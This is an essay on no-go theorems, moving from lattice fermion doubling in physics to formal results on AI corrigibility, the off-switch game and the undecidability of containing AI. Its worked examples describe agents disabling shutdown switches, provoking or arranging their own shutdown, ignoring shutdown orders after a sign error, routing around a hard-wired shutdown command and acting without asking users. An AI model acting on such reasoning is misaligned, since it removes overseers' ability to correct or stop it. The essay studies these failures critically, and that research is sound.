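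Supersymmetry may not exist in nature. Unbroken supersymmetry would give every particle a partner of the same mass, and nobody has seen a boson with the mass of an electron. If supersymmetry exists, something must break it and make the partners heavier. Dardashti (2016), in *Challenging Scientific Methodology*, listed supersymmetry among the theories that physicists had defended for decades without empirical support. A counterexample model can show that a theorem's premises are too narrow even if the model doesn't describe the world.

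### Why particles double on a lattice

The other theorem concerns computer simulation. Physicists often cannot solve the equations of the strong force by hand, so they replace continuous space and time with a lattice of points with spacing a and calculate numerically. When the theory includes fermions, the lattice version contains extra particles that the original theory does not.

The problem already appears in one dimension. In continuous space, a wave with momentum p has the form e^(ipx). Taking its derivative and dividing by i multiplies the wave by p. For a massless particle moving to the right, p is also the energy in suitable units, so the energy is zero only at p = 0. A lattice has no derivatives, so the obvious replacement is the difference between the values at the two neighbouring points, divided by the distance between them, [ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a)]/2a. Using this in place of the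 derivative and dividing by i multiplies the same wave by sin(pa)/a instead of p.

For long waves the two agree well. At pa = 0.1, the sine is 0.0998. But sin(pa)/a is zero again at p = π/a, where the wave changes sign from each point to the next. The two neighbours of any point then have equal values, so their difference is zero, as it is for a constant wave. Waves close to this one also have very low energy and behave like a second massless particle, called a doubler. The slope of the curve gives a particle's velocity, which is +1 at p = 0 and −1 at p = π/a, so the doubler moves to the left. In four dimensions each momentum component can be 0 or π/a, which makes 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one.

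A different formula for the derivative does not remove the extra zero in the energy. On a lattice, the momenta p and p + 2π/a describe the same wave, so the energy has to repeat with that period. *An Introduction to Chiral Symmetry on the Lattice* explains that a continuous function that rises through zero must pass through zero again before it repeats.

In three dimensions of space, the counterpart of moving right or left is chirality, or handedness. Massless fermions are left-handed or right-handed, and chiral symmetry lets us transform the two types independently. Holger Bech Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that doubling is unavoidable under a few plausible assumptions. Lüscher, in *Exact chiral symmetry on the lattice and the Ginsparg-Wilson relation*, gives a simple version for particles that feel no forces. It concerns the Dirac operator D, which contains the lattice version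 of the derivative, and assumes that D is the same everywhere on the lattice. D then cannot have all four of these properties:

- (a) It is local, so that the influence of distant points falls off exponentially.
- (b) At low momentum it behaves as it does in continuous space.
- (c) It has no zeros except at p = 0, and so no doublers.
- (d) It satisfies γ₅D + Dγ₅ = 0, where γ₅ is a matrix equal to +1 for one handedness and −1 for the other. This is the usual form of chiral symmetry.

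Physicists tried giving up different premises. *The Scaling of Exact and Approximate Ginsparg-Wilson Fermions* lists what several schemes give up: random lattices are not the same everywhere, "SLAC fermions" are not local, and one-sided differences violate unitarity, the rule that probabilities add up to 1. The most popular scheme, Kenneth Wilson's, adds a term proportional to [1 − cos(pa)]/a. The term is 0 at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a, so it gives the doubler a mass that becomes very large as the lattice gets finer, but it also breaks chiral symmetry.

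### An extra dimension and a redefined symmetry

The way out appeared in print within about a year. In 1982 Paul Ginsparg and Wilson proposed replacing (d) with

γ₅D + Dγ₅ = aDγ₅D.

The right-hand side shrinks as the lattice gets finer, so the usual symmetry returns in the limit. At the momenta where the sine vanishes, the operators used in practice reduce to a single number λ. Under (d), 2λ must be 0, so there is a massless particle at each of these momenta. Under the new relation, 2λ = aλ², so λ can also be 2/a. The real particle can have λ = 0 while the doublers have λ = 2/a and become too heavy to matter.

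Hardly anyone noticed Ginsparg and Wilson's relation. According to *Lattice Perturbation Theory*, people believed for many years that Nielsen and Ninomiya had settled the question. *Recent developments from lattice QCD* attributes the neglect to a more practical problem, which was that Ginsparg and Wilson had no explicit example of an operator that satisfied their relation.

In 1992, David Kaplan instead put the fermions on a five-dimensional lattice and gave them a mass that changes sign across a four-dimensional wall. This binds a massless particle of one handedness to the wall, and its wave decays exponentially with distance from it. *Domain Wall Fermions and Chiral Gauge Theories* describes how, on a finite lattice, the partner of opposite handedness still exists but sits on a second wall far away. *Chiral symmetry on the lattice* suggests that it might be better to regard the extra dimension,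 which need not be real, as a label that distinguishes many copies of an ordinary four-dimensional fermion.

Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger developed this idea further. Neuberger's *Exactly massless quarks on the lattice* (1997) gave an explicit formula for a four-dimensional operator that has no doublers and satisfies the Ginsparg–Wilson relation. DeGrand's *The Ginsparg-Wilson relation and overlap fermions* (2025) shows that the same operator describes the massless particle on the wall in five dimensions, so the two ways of avoiding the theorem are closely related.

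Lüscher completed the argument in 1998 by proving that any operator D satisfying the relation has an exact symmetry, even on a coarse lattice. The symmetry is the usual chiral transformation with γ₅ replaced by γ₅(1 − aD/2). This does not contradict Nielsen and Ninomiya, because their proof assumes the usual form of the transformation. They stated that assumption explicitly as premise (d), but physicists had read it as the definition of chiral symmetry when it was only one way to represent that symmetry on a lattice.

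Neuberger's operator takes more computing time than Wilson's. Wilson's operator connects each point only to its neighbours, so most entries in its matrix are zero, whereas Neuberger's connects every point to every other, although the connections weaken exponentially with distance. According to DeGrand, the main bottleneck is finding the sign of a very large matrix.

### The Standard Model on a lattice

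Lüscher's symmetry works well for the strong force, which treats left- and right-handed particles alike. The weak force treats them differently, which makes the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles, a "chiral gauge theory". Such theories are harder to put on a lattice. Because D depends on the surrounding force field, so does the set of states that count as left-handed. Each set comes with an arbitrary phase, and physicists must choose the phases consistently for all fields without breaking gauge invariance, the symmetry on which the theory of forces is built. Lüscher solved this problem for forces that resemble electromagnetism, but the Standard Model needs more complicated ones.

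Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, solved this problem for a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. The construction fixes the phase by comparing the fermions on a series of finer and finer lattices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model led the proof, following a strategy that Craig had proposed. Craig calls the result one "of principle, rather than practice", and how to define the theory in continuous spacetime is still an open question. A month later, Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, described a simpler variant, which Stephen Hsu had proposed independently. It keeps the forces on the lattice but fills in their values between the points and puts the fermions in continuous space, which avoids doubling because there are no lattice fermions.

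Neither construction is practical for simulations yet. Lattice calculations usually rely on Monte Carlo methods, which pick field configurations at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. In a chiral theory the weights are generally complex numbers, which cannot serve as probabilities. Lootens and Singh (2026), in *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*, avoided Monte Carlo in a much simpler model with one dimension of space. It has left-movers with charges 3 and 4 and right-movers with charges 5 and 0, which is consistent because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². They faced another no-go result, since a lattice with finitely many states per site cannot reproduce the full chiral symmetry with all its quantum effects. They therefore kept only a six-step version of this continuous symmetry. A measure of how many massless particles remain was 1.002, close to the predicted value of 1.

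Lootens and Singh present this as the first simulation of a chiral gauge theory from first principles. Cohen, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer*, point to earlier numerical work on one two-dimensional model, so whether it was first depends on what counts as such a simulation. Cohen and colleagues studied a closely related model on a laptop, without a space lattice, and their results agreed with the known exact solution.

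Physicists have also proved new no-go theorems. *Locality from Nonlocality* (2026) describes lattice models that have a single chiral particle and a symmetry that does not act on each site separately. These models avoid Nielsen and Ninomiya's theorem but obey a newer one by Lukasz Fidkowski and Cenke Xu.

### How much the record supports

Dardashti argues that no-go theorems are "go theorems" mainly from their structure, but also sketches an argument from history. Physicists got around the theorems of von Neumann, Coleman and Mandula, and Nielsen and Ninomiya. They also found many exceptions to a 1980 theorem by Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten, which seemed to show that gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, cannot be made of smaller particles. If so many no-go theorems have failed to rule out what they seemed to forbid, perhaps current ones will fail too.

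Selection bias weakens this argument. Historians and physicists write more about dramatic reversals than about theorems that simply hold. Four reversals would be a high rate among eight important no-go theorems but a low one among eighty. Dardashti does not give a total, and it would be hard to agree on which theorems to count.

Bell's theorem and the no-cloning theorem of 1982 both still stand. The no-cloning theorem shows that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose that a device copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the device must turn the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two copies of the superposition would instead be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state. Physicists have since designed devices that make imperfect copies, but quantum cryptography relies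 only on perfect copying being impossible.

What the reversals do establish is that experts can accept a valid no-go theorem for years while a way around it exists. They also show where to look, because the way around was often already in print:

| Theorem | Premise that failed | Early publication of the alternative | When it changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystallographic restriction | Order requires exact repetition | Penrose tilings, 1974 | 1982 to 1992 |
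| Von Neumann | Averages add within every group | Hermann's objection, 1935 | 1952 to 1966 |
| Coleman–Mandula | Symmetries form an ordinary Lie algebra | Graded Lie algebras, 1955 | 1971 to 1975 |
| Nielsen–Ninomiya | Chiral symmetry keeps its usual form | Ginsparg–Wilson relation, 1982 | 1997 to 1998 |

This pattern also comes from theorems that physicists are known to have avoided, so we cannot use it to judge whether a theorem that still stands can be avoided. It does suggest that neighbouring fields and neglected papers are worth searching.

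The theorems that survived differ from those that were overturned in the evidence for their premises. Many experiments support the linearity of quantum mechanics, on which no-cloning depends, but none had supported additivity within von Neumann's hypothetical groups or the restriction to commutators. Chiral symmetry had good support in continuous space, but that was not evidence for one particular way of writing it on a lattice. The overturned theorems did not all rest on unstated premises, since von Neumann stated the one that failed, as did Nielsen and Ninomiya in the simple version of their theorem. With so few cases, chosen in hindsight, the link between evidence and survival is only a hypothesis.

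This history is a reason to check whether each premise of a theorem about AI is supported by evidence from the systems people apply the theorem to, or was only convenient for the proof. We still shouldn't assume from it that any particular theorem will be overturned.

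## 2015 to 2018: the first theorems about agents that accept being switched off

The physics theorems that failed had all discouraged people from attempting something, but the early theorems about corrigibility also include a reassuring one. In 2015, "Corrigibility" showed that some natural ways of making an agent accept shutdown go wrong. In 2016, "The Off-Switch Game" proved that a robot will let a person switch it off if the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person makes no mistakes. Readers can easily take either result to show more than its proof supports.

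### Four conditions and a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term to AI safety. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford, and they listed four things that a corrigible system must do:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
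3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They then studied a much smaller problem. An agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions, or rules for scoring outcomes. The normal one, U_N, is their first and possibly mistaken attempt to state their goals. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function. An agent that maximises this function should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only machines that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue U_N.

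Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to manipulate its programmers, rather than one that was penalized for doing so. A penalized agent would still gain by influencing its programmers, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition had missed. They compared adding penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

The simplest combination gives a fixed score c for shutting down after a press. The delivery robot from earlier scores 10 for a delivery, faces a 30% chance of shutdown and loses 1 point if it disables its switch. Its expected score is 7 + 0.3c if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the switch if c is below about 6.7. Suppose it could also provoke someone into switching it off, for example by driving dangerously, and would lose 1 point for doing so. Its score would then be c − 1, which is the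 highest of the three once c exceeds about 11.4.

Any score between these limits works, but the range narrows as the robot loses fewer points by interfering. If it loses only 0.1 points, c must lie between about 9.7 and 10.1. The right score also changes as the robot works. If it picks up a second parcel worth another 10 points, a shutdown score of 10 is too low, and the robot again gains by disabling the switch.

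### Utility indifference

The proposed remedy was to recalculate the shutdown score continually. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea as follows:

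1. For each possible first action a, calculate the score the agent expects from U_N if nobody presses the button.
2. Calculate the score it expects from U_S if someone does.
3. Add the difference to U_S as a correction, f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so the value of any first action is E[U_N | no press; a]. This value doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so the agent will not give up any expected utility just to change that probability. If someone presses the button, the first action has already fixed the correction. The agent can then improve its score only through U_S, so it shuts down.

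The same formula causes the proposal's failures. Before the press, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. Suppose it is building a drone, and fitting a stop button would lower its score by 0.01 points. It leaves the stop button out, because that button is useful only in a case the agent treats as impossible. Even if U_S deducted a million points for an unstoppable drone, the correction would add them back.

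The agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 under U_N if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. But suppose it can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if doing so could stop the coin from landing tails.

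These failures affect all four conditions:

| Condition | Result under utility indifference |
|---|---|
| Tolerate shutdown | Partly met: the agent shuts down after a press, but may remove a device that would press the button after good news |
| Do not manipulate | Not met: if people tend to press the button after events that score well, the agent gains by changing that tendency |
| Repair safety measures | Not ensured: the agent will not pay even a tiny cost to fix the button |
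| Preserve the ability to shut down | Not met: the agent will not pay even a tiny cost to make new machines stoppable |

### What the 2015 theorems leave open

Soares and colleagues proved these failures for particular ways of combining two utility functions. They concluded only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of this kind would work, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. They did not prove that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals.

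Their paper includes that stronger claim only as background. The introduction cites earlier, mostly informal arguments that almost all rational agents have reasons to preserve their goals and resist correction, and a reader could easily take the theorems as proof of this. Later descriptions have also stated the results more strongly. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes Elliott Thornley's later shutdown theorems, which extend the 2015 results, as proof that standard decision theory makes it "impossible" to design agents that are both useful and possible to shut down.

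The two main failures depend on different premises. The agent builds the arm because, under the formula, an unpressed button counts as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues thought that conditional reasoning based on what the agent's actions cause might fix this. In Dardashti's terms, the suspect part is the mathematical structure. The drone is a harder case, because an agent cannot act exactly like a U_N maximiser before the press and also spend resources to keep its machines stoppable. At least one of those requirements must be relaxed. If programmers relax the first, they have to decide how much the agent should spend on preserving shutdown, and Soares and colleagues had no answer to that question.

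The background claim has also drawn objections. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh the benefits of staying on. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent pursues a goal without resisting shutdown, although it violates the requirement not to cause the press. Soares and colleagues had worried that an agent like this might do harm to make people press the button. Goldstein considers the problem less serious, partly because an agent with access to its own off button could press it itself.

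### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, started from a different design. Their robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is not sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it has three options:

- **Act** without asking, which yields U.
- **Switch off**, which yields 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting. The human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

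Assume that the human knows U and allows the action only if U is not negative. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, U or 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The average therefore cannot be lower than either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than either alternative, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

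The human's choice must depend on U. If the off switch worked at random and the action went ahead with probability p, deferring would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. A perfect human blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e, which falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

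The more confident the robot is, the fewer errors it takes to make deferring a worse choice than acting:

| Probability that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that human error mattered. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. In their model of an imperfect human, mistakes become less likely as the stakes rise. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures irrationality. If β is 5, the human wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 12% of the time.

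In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) worked out exactly when a robot defers to such a human. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. With σ = 10 and β = 5, the limit on |μ| is 10, so a robot that expects the action to be worth 5 defers. If further learning halves σ without changing μ, the limit falls to 2.5 and the robot acts without asking.

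Designers could keep the robot uncertain by making it learn less from evidence than it should, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### A reassuring theorem can mislead too

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that machines are safer if their designers leave them suitably uncertain about their goals. Neth (2025) writes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, considers the result an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

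If a premise of a safety guarantee fails, people may rely on a system that is unsafe. That could be a worse mistake than giving up on something achievable because of a no-go theorem with a false premise. The proof of the off-switch theorem is correct, but its guarantee applies to a real robot only if the premises hold for that robot and the people who use it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named several limits themselves. Their game lasts one round, and they left errors in the robot's model to future work. The human is also the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself.

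### Carey and the sign error

Within a year, Carey (2017) published the first detailed criticism, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which examined what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of models that includes the off-switch game, a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows.

In Carey's example, the robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the code contains a sign error, which makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot is uncertain, in line with the theorem, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's 1, so nothing it can learn from the human changes its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down.

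The error and the disaster coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so people would do better not to use the robot.

Carey then gave the robot a hard-wired shutdown command. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the states where the command works, it takes that route and the problem returns.

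Carey notes, without working out a case, that a wrong prior (the robot's beliefs before it learns anything) could cause the same failure. For example, a robot that assigned zero probability to harm and knew that people sometimes make mistakes would treat every attempt to switch it off as an error.

Soares and colleagues had published a version of this objection before the theorem. They considered an agent designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction but uncertain about what provides it. Such an agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they expected it to resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no uncertainty about the goal itself, which the programmers had got wrong.

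### Neth on learning and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967. Neth examined the theorem's assumptions and found several ways a robot might fail to defer.

The robot has to maximise expected utility. An agent that follows an alternative theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it might be misleading. The robot must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably know this about itself. According to Neth, if there is any non-zero chance that the agent will update wrongly, there is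 some situation in which it should reject information.

Even a robot that satisfies these premises might not defer if it could misunderstand the human. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always matches her preference. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

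Rob still values information in this case. At ε = 2%, listening to Alice and then deciding freely is worth 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said. Deferring is worth about 39.7, because it commits Rob to following her answer. The information theorem therefore supports listening to people, but not necessarily obeying them.

The original paper had already shown that human error can make deferring a bad choice, so the hotel example partly illustrates a known result. Neth's more important contribution is to question whether the game still serves its purpose. Researchers wanted robots to defer because a correct utility function is so hard to write down. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

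Benavoli and colleagues question another premise, that people can always rank their options. Someone forced to choose between two things they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot will treat these reversals as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to the person. AI companies commonly train language models on such forced choices.

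### Private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this premise in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, but still assumed that the human is perfectly rational and has the same goals as the AI.

In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

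| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which kind of code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though nobody makes a mistake.

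Garber and colleagues also found two cases in which the reassuring result still holds. Always deferring is an optimal plan if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, or if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. But if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, never deferring is optimal. This is a serious limitation, because people worry most about being able to shut down systems that know far more than they do.

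Partial improvements in the user's information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, a more selective plan becomes possible. This plan raises the average value from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. Giving the assistant more ways to send messages can also make it defer less, unless it can communicate everything.

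### Replies and repairs

One reply is that a robot should sometimes disobey, because people make mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate between Smitha Milli and colleagues and Carey over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Neth accepts that disobedience can be rational from the robot's point of view, and that outsiders might agree if its prior is reasonable. But the off switch matters most when the prior is unreasonable.

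*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes two points in defence of the original authors: as far as its writers know, those authors never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions, and any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. This is a fair defence of the theorem. But for a last-resort safeguard, Carey has the stronger argument, which is that a shutdown button exists for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on a flawless prior and reward function.

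The post also tests three other premises and repairs some of the failures:

- **One round.** Suppose that the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to a bad proposal by switching the robot off. The robot does better to stay on and propose something else. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off" removes this incentive.
- **A rational human.** People find long plans hard to judge, so a robot has more reason to overrule them. It can ask about small steps instead.
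- **Free feedback.** Asking about every small step takes up the human's time, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

The last two repairs work against each other, since small questions are easier to answer but there are more of them. According to the post, the robots in its examples usually pause or act cautiously when they fail to defer, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human just rejected. The post suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In reply to a similar argument, Neth says that one failure could be irreversible and that nobody has shown failures to be rare.

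Agrawal and colleagues proved that two robots that would each defer alone also defer as a pair if the value of their two actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. If the actions interact so that their values don't add, the pair may stop deferring even though each robot would still defer alone.

Other designs rely less on the robot's uncertainty. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module, and no incentive to damage or avoid it, even if its other goals were wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference strict priority over the task, and proves a guarantee that covers the partially observable game.

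## 2016 to 2026: proofs that no procedure can verify or contain an AI

Carey wanted a shutdown module simple enough for programmers to verify. Since 2016, several researchers have offered proofs that no procedure can verify or contain an advanced AI. Most build on a 1936 theorem about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm gives the correct answer for every program and input.

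Suppose that such an algorithm, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and halts if H outputs "no". When D receives its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

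In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program ever prints the letter X. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that silently runs T on I and then prints X. The new program prints X if and only if T halts on I, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints X would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

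### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this method to harm. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. They considered a best case, in which people can define harm precisely. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D that describes the state of the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Their proof has four steps:

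1. Take any program T and input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a routine that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such procedure.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that its program can simulate any other program and that its input can be anything such a simulator could run. Engineers already verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed this approach because they thought a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to be unrestricted.

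Their definition of "containable" is stricter than the everyday meaning because it requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. A machine that nobody switches on is harmless, but it does not count as contained. A controller that blocks anything it cannot prove safe fails the definition for the same reason.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its clock is still predictable.

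### A survey of impossibility results

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than 40 results and conjectures and sorted them by mechanism into five categories. Deduction covers the limits of proof and computation, including the containment result. Indistinguishability results arise because different causes can produce the same data, and induction results arise because many theories fit any finite set of observations. The other two categories are trade-offs between goals and problems that take too much computation to solve.

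They found that some of the theorems are too specific or have "implicit assumptions that limit application". Their comments on four results about advanced AI show what they meant:

| Result | Claim | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | People cannot safely stay in control of a superior intelligence | The proof covers only literal obedience to orders, in self-referential cases, and would apply equally to controlling a human or oneself |
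| Unpredictability | Nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman system will do | The proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and allows predictions that are good but imperfect |
| Unexplainability | Some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible | The argument treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |
| Uninterruptibility | Under certain conditions, nobody can switch an intelligent agent off | There is no general proof, and the answer depends on the assumptions |

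Yampolskiy had published the first of these results, so the survey is partly self-criticism.

Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable, but that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees. This is right for a method that must work on every system, but too strong as a claim about each individual system.

### Every program and this program

The undecidability results all depend on the same demanding premise, which is that one procedure must judge every possible program, always give an answer and never make a mistake. Here is a program for the delivery robot:

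```
repeat 10 times:
    measure the distance to the nearest obstacle
    if it is less than 1 metre, end the program
    otherwise drive forward 10 centimetres
```

The program goes through the loop at most ten times, so it always halts. It never drives the robot more than a metre in total, and it never moves the robot after a reading below 1 metre. We have proved this for every possible series of sensor readings. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because we only had to judge one program.

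Much real software is also easier to check than the theorem suggests. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that a program must halt if all its loops have fixed limits. Microsoft's TERMINATOR project did well at finding out whether programs could hang the operating system.

A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in Turing's sense, because either the algorithm that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" answers it correctly. Finding out which one does can be very hard. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so we have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program halts. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that, for any fixed, consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, there are programs for which the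 axioms don't settle whether they halt. A system could therefore be safe even though nobody can prove it from the axioms they accept.

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. As of 2016, the record-holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs of that size behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved whether they halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record. There is still no general algorithm for finding busy beavers, but people were able to prove whether these particular programs halt.

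Restricting attention to one program does not always make harm predictable. If a system can run any program it receives, its inputs play the role of the programs in Turing's proof, and no procedure can predict for every input whether harm will follow. Engineers can avoid having to make this prediction. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a page contains, and its designers protect the user's files by blocking all such code from accessing them.

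A proof about a program also leaves out the physical world. Even with such a proof, the robot may hit a glass door that its sensor misses. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue separately that perfect guarantees are impossible because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, a limit that also applies to bridges and aircraft.

### Building systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI. They conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, starting with a guarantee that the system halts.

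A standard neural network performs a fixed number of simple calculations, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, one could in principle try all 2^L inputs and test each output with a "judge", a function that returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An input of 20 bits would require about a million tests, but testing every possible page of text would take far too long. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output during use and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge.

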